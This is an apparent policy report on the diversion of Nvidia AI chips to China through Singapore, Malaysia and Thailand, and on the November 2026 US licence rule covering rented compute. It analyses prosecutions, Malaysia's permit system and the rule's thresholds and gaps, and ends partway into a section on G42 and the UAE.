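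American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and inspected it in Singapore with local law enforcement in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites US authorities as saying that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that same month. But Nvidia also defended the company publicly in 2025, telling CNBC after several site visits that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud" within US rules, CryptoRank reported. The US Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation.

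Singapore's own inquiry concerns suspected false declarations in server purchases, according to *What is Megaspeed and why are firms like it suspected of smuggling* (Ng, 2026). The home affairs ministry has named Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who was then one of Megaspeed's key controllers, as one of the people under investigation. It said she was not based in Singapore and that the inquiry was not about espionage.

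Evidence also came from Indonesia, where officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary earlier in 2026 as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. According to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, they found unused server racks with no processors, which suggests that nobody installed the chips there. Ang also reports an allegation, untested in court, that Megaspeed funnelled more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries. That amount is well above the earlier import figure.

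Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. It has opened an internal inquiry into its export practices, according to *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the company has also announced an audit to account for all its restricted chips. A full audit checked by outsiders could show where the 50,000 processors are.

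In late November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist before Singapore had finished investigating the company, and a day later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Blacklisting is an administrative measure, so it doesn't establish that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

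### Thailand and the Supermicro servers

In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted several Supermicro employees over the $2.5 billion of servers that make up the largest item on Epoch AI's list. They allege that the employees arranged sales to a pass-through buyer, identified in the indictment as Company-1. They say that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many machines and that a network of brokers sent most of them on to China. They give an explicit figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, went to China.

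Two months after the indictment, US authorities publicly flagged a Bangkok company with ties to Thailand's national AI programme, according to Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War*. They alleged that it had helped Alibaba and other Chinese firms obtain diverted Nvidia servers worth billions of dollars. The amount is similar to the one in the Supermicro indictment, but that is not enough to identify the Bangkok company as Company-1.

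Thailand had already been warned, since by July 2025 Washington was preparing licence requirements for AI chips sent to Thailand and Malaysia, according to Fulcrum. The clearest Thai response came in November 2026, after BIS had announced such a requirement. Kirida Bhaopichitr, the vice minister for commerce, told CNBC that Thailand was "prepared" for the rule and did not want to be a hub for moving American chips to China, Ang reports. Officials would therefore look more closely at the companies involved, especially data centres. This promise of closer supervision came six months after the reports about the Bangkok company.

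Regulators' limited capacity may be part of the difficulty. Fulcrum argues that many regulators in Southeast Asia lack the staff and data to trace a company's owners through layers of holding companies in places such as the Cayman Islands. The Bangkok company's connection to the national AI programme probably makes prosecution more awkward, because it could damage a project the Thai government wants to succeed.

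Poor information-sharing is a problem even for a well-equipped government. In April 2026 an opposition member of Singapore's Parliament asked whether Washington had reported any Singaporean involvement in the March indictment. Shanmugam replied that the US had not approached Singapore about it (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls*, 2026). American investigators hold the suppliers' records, which police in a transit state may need to prove that a local buyer lied.

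### What the prosecutions achieve

The arrests have not clearly closed the route. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) reports that US authorities arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a California server business, on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million worth of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork. Some of these servers contained RTX 5090 chips, which went on sale only in early 2025, so at least part of the alleged traffic must be fairly recent, though it may have ended well before the arrest.

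Rajaraman and colleagues point out that investigators usually reconstruct diversion from shipping and payment records months or years after it happens. The delays in four of the cases support this.

| Case | Earliest date given | First charges or sanction | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 (first alleged export) | August 2025 | 34 months |
| Aperia | November 2023 (first alleged lie) | February 2025 | 15 months |
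| Megaspeed | 2024 (start of US inquiry) | November 2026 | at least 22 months |
| Supermicro | April 2025 (shipments specified in the indictment) | March 2026 | 11 months |

The true delays for Megaspeed and Supermicro are probably longer, because an inquiry normally begins after the conduct that prompted it, and the Supermicro scheme may have begun before April 2025. By the time a case becomes public, the buyer in China may have been using the chips for a year or more, and a court in Singapore or California has no practical way to recover them.

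Investigations can cut off supply sooner than trials do. BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the blacklisting. Each step blocked future sales by one supplier without anyone proving a crime. Prosecution adds some deterrence, though mainly for people within the court's reach. A company director in Singapore now risks prison and the loss of a house, but the customer in China who placed the order risks much less.

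The November 2026 licence requirement also applied to Singapore, even though it had prosecuted intermediaries. In a joint statement, two ministries said that Singapore did not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws, including export controls. Tan had told Parliament almost exactly the same thing 21 months earlier. The ministries also said they were talking to the US government about securing "trusted access" to advanced chips for Singapore companies, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026).

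## Malaysia: from a US request to a national permit system

Many of the servers in the Singapore cases went next to Malaysia. While Singapore relied on its existing fraud laws, Malaysia introduced a permit rule in July 2025 for advanced AI chips leaving or passing through the country. The November 2026 licence requirement covered Malaysia despite this rule.

### The data-centre boom and the March 2025 request

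In 2021 Malaysia approved RM1.25 billion of data-centre investment, 0.4 percent of all the investment it approved that year. In the first half of 2026 it approved RM95.8 billion (about US$24 billion), 43.9 percent of the total (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). The main hub is Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. By November 2026 the country had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

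People in the industry told Teoh that about half of the existing 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half were used entirely for AI chips, it could power very roughly 500,000 H100s. The real number is probably lower, because some of the capacity runs social media and online shopping. The estimate of half is an informed guess, because Malaysia doesn't require data centres to disclose their end users.

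In February 2025 the trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, denied that smugglers were sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia. He said the country was committed to multilateral export controls, according to Ahmad Rashid's *Malaysia Committed To Export Controls, Denies AI Chip Smuggling Claims To China*. As in Singapore, that commitment didn't cover the American chip controls.

The next month Zafrul told the Financial Times that Washington wanted Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. Fortune reported that the aim was to ensure servers reached the intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". Zafrul formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten regulation of data centres. In April the police opened an investigation into the diversion allegations.

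Most of the planned AI data centres depended on buying Nvidia chips without a US licence, which gave Washington leverage. Baker Botts' *Post recission forecasting the trajectory of the new U.S. AI chip policy* presents Malaysia's permit rule as a response to the controls that Washington was reportedly drafting for Malaysia and Thailand by July.

### What the permit rule covers

On 14 July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that exports, transshipments and transits of high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit. In *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), MITI urged companies to respect their international obligations so as to avoid "secondary sanctions", meaning penalties on foreign firms for dealings that Washington opposes. The ministry acted under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a law on goods that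 could contribute to weapons of mass destruction.

The technical thresholds are largely the American ones. They combine total processing performance (TPP), which measures a chip's speed, with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The density test catches smaller chips that pack a lot of computing power into little space. The thresholds in MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* reduce to three cases:

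| TPP | Performance density at which the rule applies |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a TPP of just under 5,000, and the H100 has nearly 16,000. The rule also covers servers that contain such chips. It exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres.

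An exporter must email a form to the ministry at least 30 days before the chips move, even if they only pass through a free-trade zone. The form must state the model and quantity, the end user, the route and the final destination. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*, a permit application must include a re-export licence from the chips' country of origin. Malaysia's approval for American chips therefore depends on US approval.

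A person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company can be fined up to RM20 million (about US$5 million). That would buy about 150 Nvidia processors at the average price Megaspeed reportedly paid, so the threat of prison is probably the stronger deterrent. Breaking the rule unknowingly carries half the maximum penalties.

The rule may also have a large legal gap. The section of the Act behind it requires notice only when an exporter knows or has reason to suspect that the goods will support weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) points out that a plain reading would exempt an exporter with no such suspicion. A trader sending H100s to a Chinese shopping platform could argue that the duty never applied. In its guideline, however, the ministry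 tells exporters to file the form for any chip that meets the thresholds.

Malaysia could close the gap by adding the chips to its Strategic Items List, because goods on that list need a permit whatever the exporter suspects. The ministry was considering this in July 2025. A year later, Malaysia still described the chips as "unlisted" goods in its notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

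### Few visible results

The day after the announcement, Zafrul said the ministry had found no evidence of AI chip smuggling, according to Bernama's *MITI Finds No Evidence Of AI Chips Smuggling* (2025). The authorities have made at least one interception, of the $12.2 million server shipment. As of late November 2026, they do not appear to have announced any prosecutions under the rule or published counts of inspections or of permits granted or refused.

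The police investigation had lasted 19 months by then. MITI leads it, working with the central bank, the tax authority, the communications regulator and customs, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). Home minister Saifuddin Nasution Ismail called the investigation very complex.

Outsiders can't tell whether the rule reduced the flow of chips, because so little has been published about its enforcement. An absence of prosecutions could mean that the rule deterred smugglers, or that they went undetected, since no form is filed for chips that leave under a false description. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records is consistent with such shipments.

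### The October 2025 trade agreement

The United States backed its next demand with a different threat, tariffs. On 26 October 2025 President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed a trade agreement under which Malaysia would "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia would also stop its companies from backfilling, which means selling a restricted buyer what American firms no longer can, and would cooperate in restricting dealings with companies on US blacklists. In return, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its own export controls. The text, published by The American Presidency Project as *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), does not promise Malaysia any chips.

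Malaysia's more immediate gain was a 19 percent tariff, with exemptions for some goods. The government warned that without the agreement, exporters would face tariffs of 24 percent or more, and that Malaysia's RM56.2 billion of annual semiconductor exports to the United States could face separate high tariffs.

Critics at home called the agreement an "act of surrender". Zafrul told lawmakers that this was the "geopolitical reality" of dealing with the world's largest economy, according to The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. The government also played down the export-control terms, which MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) described as mere cooperation, subject to Malaysian law. Malaysia would have acted through its own regulations, but "align with all" is a much stronger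 commitment than the ministry described.

Critics also objected to a clause that let Washington end the agreement if Malaysia made a trade deal, for instance with China, that harmed essential US interests. China was one of Malaysia's largest foreign investors, and Fulcrum warns that governments in the region risk losing Chinese capital if they align too closely with Washington. Ten days after the signing, Zafrul told parliament that Malaysian data centres should have access to both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Practises Neutral, Inclusive Approach to AI Chip Access* (2025).

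The agreement is almost certainly not in force. It was to take effect 60 days after both governments confirmed in writing that they had completed their legal procedures, but Malaysia never ratified it, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose the tariffs that the agreement had reduced. The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reports that Zafrul's successor, Johari Abdul Ghani, then declared the agreement "null and void". RANE's *Kuala Lumpur declares trade deal null and void* (2026) describes its legal status as unclear because neither government had given written notice of termination. The permit rule rests on Malaysian law and was unaffected.

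### November 2026

The Megaspeed scandal put Malaysian enforcement under scrutiny, and the government's first answers were confused. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Two days later he said he "cannot see what law" would apply if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day the ministry said it had never cleared Speedmatrix and was checking with customs whether the company had re-exported any chips.

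The ministry also said it was working closely with Singapore and the United States, but the three governments don't seem to have been sharing much evidence. Anwar said the same day that neither country had sent Malaysia a formal request about Megaspeed, and Singapore had just complained that American investigators had given it limited help with its own inquiry.

After BIS announced the new licence requirement, Johari said that data centres in Malaysia should comply with it and that the government would inform all 117 approved projects once Washington provided the details. The government would also ask how the rule treated services to third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari still wanted proof of illegal re-exports, including shipping manifests, before accusing anyone. On 19 November his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, told parliament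 that Malaysia would review past shipments under its own laws, as Alhadjri and Zain reported in *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (2026).

When Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, Malaysia's investment agency prepared to advise data centres not to host, lease space to or serve any of them. The advice would not be binding, but an operator that ignored it could lose access to American chips. MITI pointed out that one of the three companies Washington had listed under Malaysia was Indonesian and had no data centre in Malaysia.

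Lenders had reacted before the US rule was public. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled by 13 November, and that they expected delays of up to six months while the industry waited for clarity from Washington. One investment banker said that if the chips can't come in, "you can't even offer any compute". YTL Power, whose group hosts Speedmatrix in Johor, lost an eighth of its market value that week.

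A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project predicted that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen" (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). The same source said that operators often reserve electricity early to lock in the price and accept a penalty if they don't use it, so some of that capacity may never have been firm. A property consultant in Johor thought that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects with mainly Chinese customers would struggle most. These estimates all come from a few people in the industry, within weeks of the shock.

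The official figures also suggest that investment may have slowed earlier. Approvals reached RM123.5 billion by the end of September, which implies about RM28 billion in the third quarter, compared with an average of RM48 billion in the first two quarters. The two totals may cover slightly different categories, and large projects make quarterly figures volatile.

### Why compliance did not spare Malaysia

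Fulcrum judges that Malaysia acted faster than its neighbours, but Malaysia didn't do quite what Washington had asked. The March 2025 request was to monitor chips arriving in Malaysia, while the July rule covers chips that leave or pass through. Importers still need no licence. In November 2026, 20 months after the request, Johari proposed a law that would make companies planning data centres disclose the operator, the location and the number of AI chips they will bring in. That would be much closer to the original request.

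American concerns had also widened to include Chinese companies' use of chips hosted in Malaysia. The July rule dealt with chips passing through the country, so even perfect enforcement would have left Chinese companies free to rent chips in Johor. The New York Times reported one such arrangement, in which Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba in YTL's data centre.

Events outside Malaysia's control also mattered. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after revelations about his relationship with Alice Huang of Megaspeed, and the episode strengthened the hawks in Washington. Singapore had not been spared either, despite its prosecutions, so better enforcement in Malaysia might not have been enough.

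Compliance may still have given Malaysia more time. The controls that Washington was drafting in July 2025 did not arrive for 16 months, and Malaysia kept approving data-centre projects while they were pending. Other American priorities, including the truce with China over rare-earth magnets, could explain the delay. But the permit rule imposed little burden on Malaysia, so it would have been worthwhile even if it delayed the controls only slightly.

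The main weakness in Malaysia's position was that Washington never committed to anything in return. Even the trade agreement provided only that the United States "may" reward cooperation. Another government facing a similar request, if it has some bargaining power, could ask for specific terms before it acts, such as continued licence-free imports for data centres that pass inspection. It would also need to publish figures on permits, inspections and tenants to show that it had kept its side of the agreement.

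## The November 2026 US rule on rented chips and five countries

On 19 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The same rule requires a licence, in any country, for chips going into a data centre that rents a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. Until then, American export law had mostly not restricted such rentals. The US Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened to punish countries that let companies get round the rule.

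### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last full week in office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). The requirement also covered the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

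The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan, could get chips with few restrictions. China and the other arms-embargoed countries could get almost none. All other countries, including the UAE and the five named in the 2026 rule, were in the middle tier.

Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards it, and large cloud companies could build beyond it with special authorisation. Even so, the cap was tight for a country that wanted to become a data-centre hub. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000 Nvidia processors in under three years.

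The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog. Just before that deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and American allies had been protesting, according to Morrison Foerster. Some of those allies had reason to object, since the rule put Poland, Israel and Switzerland in its middle tier.

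But the rule remained in the regulations. It had amended parts of the older controls, including the 2023 licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents, so exporters could not easily tell whether that requirement had lapsed too. GAO's decision added to the legal confusion, according to Holland & Knight (2026), although GAO cannot force BIS to enforce anything.

BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026, summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, that the licence requirement still applied. ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary therefore needed a licence to buy a rack of Nvidia servers, but it could still rent the same rack from a Malaysian company without one.

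### How the new rule reaches rented chips

BIS created that opening in January 2009 with an opinion that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The House bill on remote access would give BIS authority over the rental itself. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says that a widely perceived gap in the bureau's powers helped the bill pass the House.

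The November rule avoids the problem by regulating the chips. An exporter in the United States or abroad needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies significant compute to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country.

Chips delivered long ago can also fall under the rule. Under American export law, a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country can count as a transfer, which may need its own licence. Suppose a data centre in Johor opens with only Malaysian customers and signs a large Chinese customer two years later. The operator would then need a licence, even if it bought the servers second-hand and had no part in the original export.

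Foreign-made goods are usually exempt from the export regulations if American parts make up only a small share of their value. BIS doesn't allow that exemption here, so a foreign-made server that contains a controlled chip is still subject to the rule.

### What counts as significant compute

The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s or 300 of the newer B200s. A cluster of that size needs roughly one megawatt of electricity, while Malaysia's existing data centres have a capacity of about 1,400 megawatts.

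The best-documented Chinese rentals are far above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia are about eight times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider are about 50 times. The Tencent deal shows why BIS made the control worldwide, since Japan isn't one of the five countries.

A developer that stayed under the threshold could not do much frontier training. With 760 H100s at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, it would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. It could still adapt an existing model or run one for a fair number of users.

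A company could try to get round the limit by renting 700 H100s in each of ten places. BIS anticipated this, so it adds up the compute in "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition fits training fairly well, because ten sites that trained a model together would need such close connections that they would probably count as linked. But separate copies of a finished model can answer separate users without any connection between them, so a Chinese company could still assemble a lot of capacity for running models from small, unconnected rentals.

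It is less clear how the limit applies to several tenants in one building. BIS says the control covers compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of compute for "companies". If two unrelated Chinese tenants, each with 500 H100s, are counted together, operators will have to check even their small customers. If they are counted separately, a Chinese developer has a reason to rent through several companies that appear unrelated. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of adding up compute as key issues for industry to raise in the comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027.

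### Existing tenants and the recommender exemption

Data centres that were already supplying this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Operators that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This could be worse for a data centre than a fine, because it would keep its current chips but lose access to the next generation, and its other customers would have reason to leave.

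Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments for Chinese customers "contestable" and advises operators to assess their enforcement risk. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a strong complaint if BIS now treated their earlier rentals as violations.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the next video or product a user sees. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a good deal in Malaysia. Industry sources told Mustaffa that data centres there also host social media and shopping applications. Their operators may therefore be able to keep some of their Chinese customers.

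It will also be hard to police. A company like ByteDance runs recommender systems and trains language models, and can use the same chips for both. An operator that rents out whole servers can measure their power use and network traffic, but may have no right to see what software the tenant is running. The easiest remedy would be a contract that allows audits. A tenant that uses the chips only to recommend videos would have less reason to refuse such a contract.

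### The five countries

The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies to all chip sales except those to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Sales to these companies stay licence-free as long as monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A Malaysian bank or Singaporean cloud company that wants its own AI servers now needs American permission, even if it has no connection to China.

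The rule also makes it harder for companies in these countries to have advanced chips made abroad. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled AI chips, and BIS has left designers in the five countries fewer ways to rebut that presumption. This might stop schemes like Huawei's use of other design firms to get chips from TSMC.

BIS says it chose the five because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Substantial public evidence supports this for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. For Indonesia, the evidence includes at least the Megaspeed subsidiary with its empty racks. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because the large diversion cases centre on Southeast Asia. India isn't on the list, although C4ADS traced restricted chips through it.

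Washington treated the UAE more leniently, although it had worried for years about chips leaking from there too. In July 2026 it gave the Emirati government and approved firms licence-free access, after the UAE had made specific commitments in negotiations. Singapore had prosecuted intermediaries and Malaysia had created a permit system, but neither had a comparable deal. This suggests that a negotiated agreement mattered more than a record of enforcement, although the Megaspeed scandal, which broke between the two decisions, may explain part of the difference.

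The commerce secretary may also add any country to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. Any country with data centres, such as Japan or India, has to consider that possibility when a large Chinese customer turns up.

### The threat to governments

Export controls normally punish companies, and under the November rule people and companies involved in evasion could be added to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, or face a temporary export ban. But Bureau of Industry and Security officials also warned that governments that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a downgrade in the export control system.

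Import restrictions are the most clearly coercive of these measures, because they would hurt exporters that have nothing to do with data centres. Malaysia's semiconductor sales to the United States are worth far more than the rent it could lose from Chinese AI developers. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the US government cannot impose tariffs under emergency powers, so it would need another kind of restriction or another law.

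The threat is also vague, because the rule's summary doesn't define what counts as tolerating evasion. A government might be at fault for refusing to investigate, for investigating slowly, or for having no law against what a company did. Singapore, for example, has no law against a trader moving controlled chips as long as the trader doesn't lie to anyone. Vagueness can make a threat more effective, because a cautious government will do more than it needs to, but it also makes compliance harder to prove.

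The five countries already face the licence requirement, so Washington has used up part of its leverage over them. The summary gives no steps that would get a country off the list. A promise to lift the requirement after, say, a year of successful inspections would have given them a clearer reason to cooperate.

The rule's unusual authorship may explain some of this. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) staff described it in the bureau's press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Import restrictions and a country's diplomatic standing are broader matters than BIS usually handles. The rule was also politically urgent. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, which reported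 that the rule was coming, suggested that it could help the department answer its critics.

### Finding out who the customer is

The rental control depends on knowing where a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered. BIS requires data centres, foundries and exporters to perform "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership or control from China. An operator in Johor may see only a Singaporean company with a Cayman Islands shareholder. That company may resell the compute to others, and the rule also covers indirect access.

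Industry made a similar complaint in October 2025 about an earlier BIS rule, which extended blacklisting to companies at least half owned by blacklisted ones. In Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, which represents technology firms, warned that American companies would be "tied up chasing ownership records". A senior vice president at Exiger, a firm that sells supply-chain screening, replied that industry had known the change was coming and that the rule provided necessary clarity.

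The problem is more manageable for the largest rentals. Renting several thousand chips for a year involves a contract worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so the operator and its bank will want to know who is paying. The law also limits deliberate ignorance, since the export regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness that something is highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security had already asked for similar checks in January 2026, when it opened the way for H200 sales to China and required applicants to list remote users with parent companies in China and seven other places.

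A company that has actually moved its headquarters is harder to classify. If Chinese founders and investors set up a headquarters in Singapore with no Chinese parent company, the company may fall outside the licence requirement even though its engineers work in Shanghai. BIS could treat the Singapore office as a front, but it would have to decide how many executives, employees or board meetings an office needs to count as a headquarters.

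*Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry, which will make it harder for operators to get answers to such questions from BIS. Without guidance on the rule's many unclear terms, honest operators may turn away lawful customers, while dishonest ones won't ask what the rule allows. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, so American officials could not inspect them all often even with full local cooperation.

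BIS may not need to prove a crime to put pressure on a data centre operator, because it can much more easily put a hold on the operator's next chip order. A data centre has to keep buying chips to stay competitive, and nearly all of them come from Nvidia through a small number of server makers. Holds work best on large operators with expansion plans. They will do little against a company that intends to fill one building, rent it out for three years and disappear.

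### The argument over controlling cloud access

There was a reasonable case for leaving rentals unrestricted. A rented chip stays outside China, and the operator can cut off the tenant's access if relations get worse. The rent goes to companies in friendly countries, and Chinese developers keep using American hardware and software when they might otherwise help improve Huawei's.

Those advantages look weaker after a model has been trained. An engineer can carry the weights home on a hard drive, and cutting off the tenant afterwards doesn't recover them. Control over rented chips is more useful when the tenant is running models rather than training them, because the service shrinks as soon as access ends. An open rental market also undermined the controls on physical chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least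 resistance" for buyers who can't get the chips themselves, though it acknowledges that restrictions involve trade-offs with competitiveness and innovation.

BIS presented the rule as aligning remote access with the controls on shipments, but the two still differ somewhat. It will review rental licences case by case, as it does for sales of H200-class chips to China. For better chips, such as the B200, direct sales to China still face a presumption of denial. On paper, then, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting a B200 abroad than of buying one. This is defensible if the licences come with conditions, because a rental is easier to end. But BIS could reject every application, and nobody will know its practice until it has decided some cases.

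Even under a generous licensing policy, applications would give the US government its first systematic record of who rents which chips, at least among operators willing to apply.

### American clouds and Chinese chips

The five-country requirement favours American cloud companies. Google or Microsoft can send chips to its own data centre in Johor after completing some paperwork, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for a licence. Local firms could reasonably suspect a commercial motive. BIS would probably answer that it has more power over an American company, which it can investigate and punish at home.

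The exemption doesn't appear to apply to the rental control. Oracle would therefore need a licence to keep serving ByteDance in Johor after February, unless the cluster runs only recommender systems. American companies may lose some of their largest foreign customers as a result.

The rule doesn't seem to stop Chinese companies from renting more compute in American data centres, where they already rent some. It applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Virginia has not gone through any of these. Washington may accept this, since American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia without asking another government. The House bill is partly aimed at this gap. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, it would clarify that some foreign access to compute hosted in the United States falls under export control law.

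Host states might also turn to Chinese hardware. A data centre in Johor that can't get a licence for Nvidia chips could install Huawei's Ascend chips instead and keep its Chinese tenants. Malaysia's government said in 2025 that its data centres should have access to both. Switching to Huawei would work against another American aim, getting the world to adopt American technology, which BIS repeated when it announced the rule.

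For now the shift is likely to be small. Chinese companies rent and smuggle Nvidia chips because they can't get enough good ones at home, so each Ascend chip installed in Malaysia is one fewer for a data centre in China. If Chinese production grows enough to leave a surplus for export, Nvidia could lose a large market because of the same licence requirement.

### First responses

China hawks in Washington welcomed the rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said it showed that America was "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

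Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia have not openly defied the rule, but Malaysia asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Operators can't comply with much confidence until they know which customers they have to count.

Anwar Ibrahim took a firmer position in parliament on 1 December. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies go only to the United States. He said it would not accept terms that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. Anwar said he had told President Trump this at a recent meeting in Manila.

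Anwar's statement was less of a refusal than it sounds, because he was talking about factories, while the November rule concerns American chips arriving in Malaysia and the customers who use them. Malaysia can welcome a Chinese chip plant and still tell its data centres to follow the rule. Doing both also suits Malaysia financially, since American companies accounted for about RM60 billion of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and Chinese companies for about RM38 billion.

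## G42 and the UAE: giving up Huawei for American chips

The UAE's favourable treatment in 2026 followed three years of bargaining with Washington, which began in 2023 when US officials told the UAE that G42, its leading AI company, had to choose between American and Chinese technology. G42 seems to have removed its Huawei equipment. It also gave up its shares in Chinese companies, though these went to another company overseen by the man who also oversees G42. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42.

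### G42 and its Chinese partners

G42 is an AI and cloud computing company founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Time describes Sheikh Tahnoon as the steward of a $1.5 trillion empire that includes two sovereign wealth funds. His private investment firm, Royal Group, is G42's parent company, according to Bloomberg (2024).

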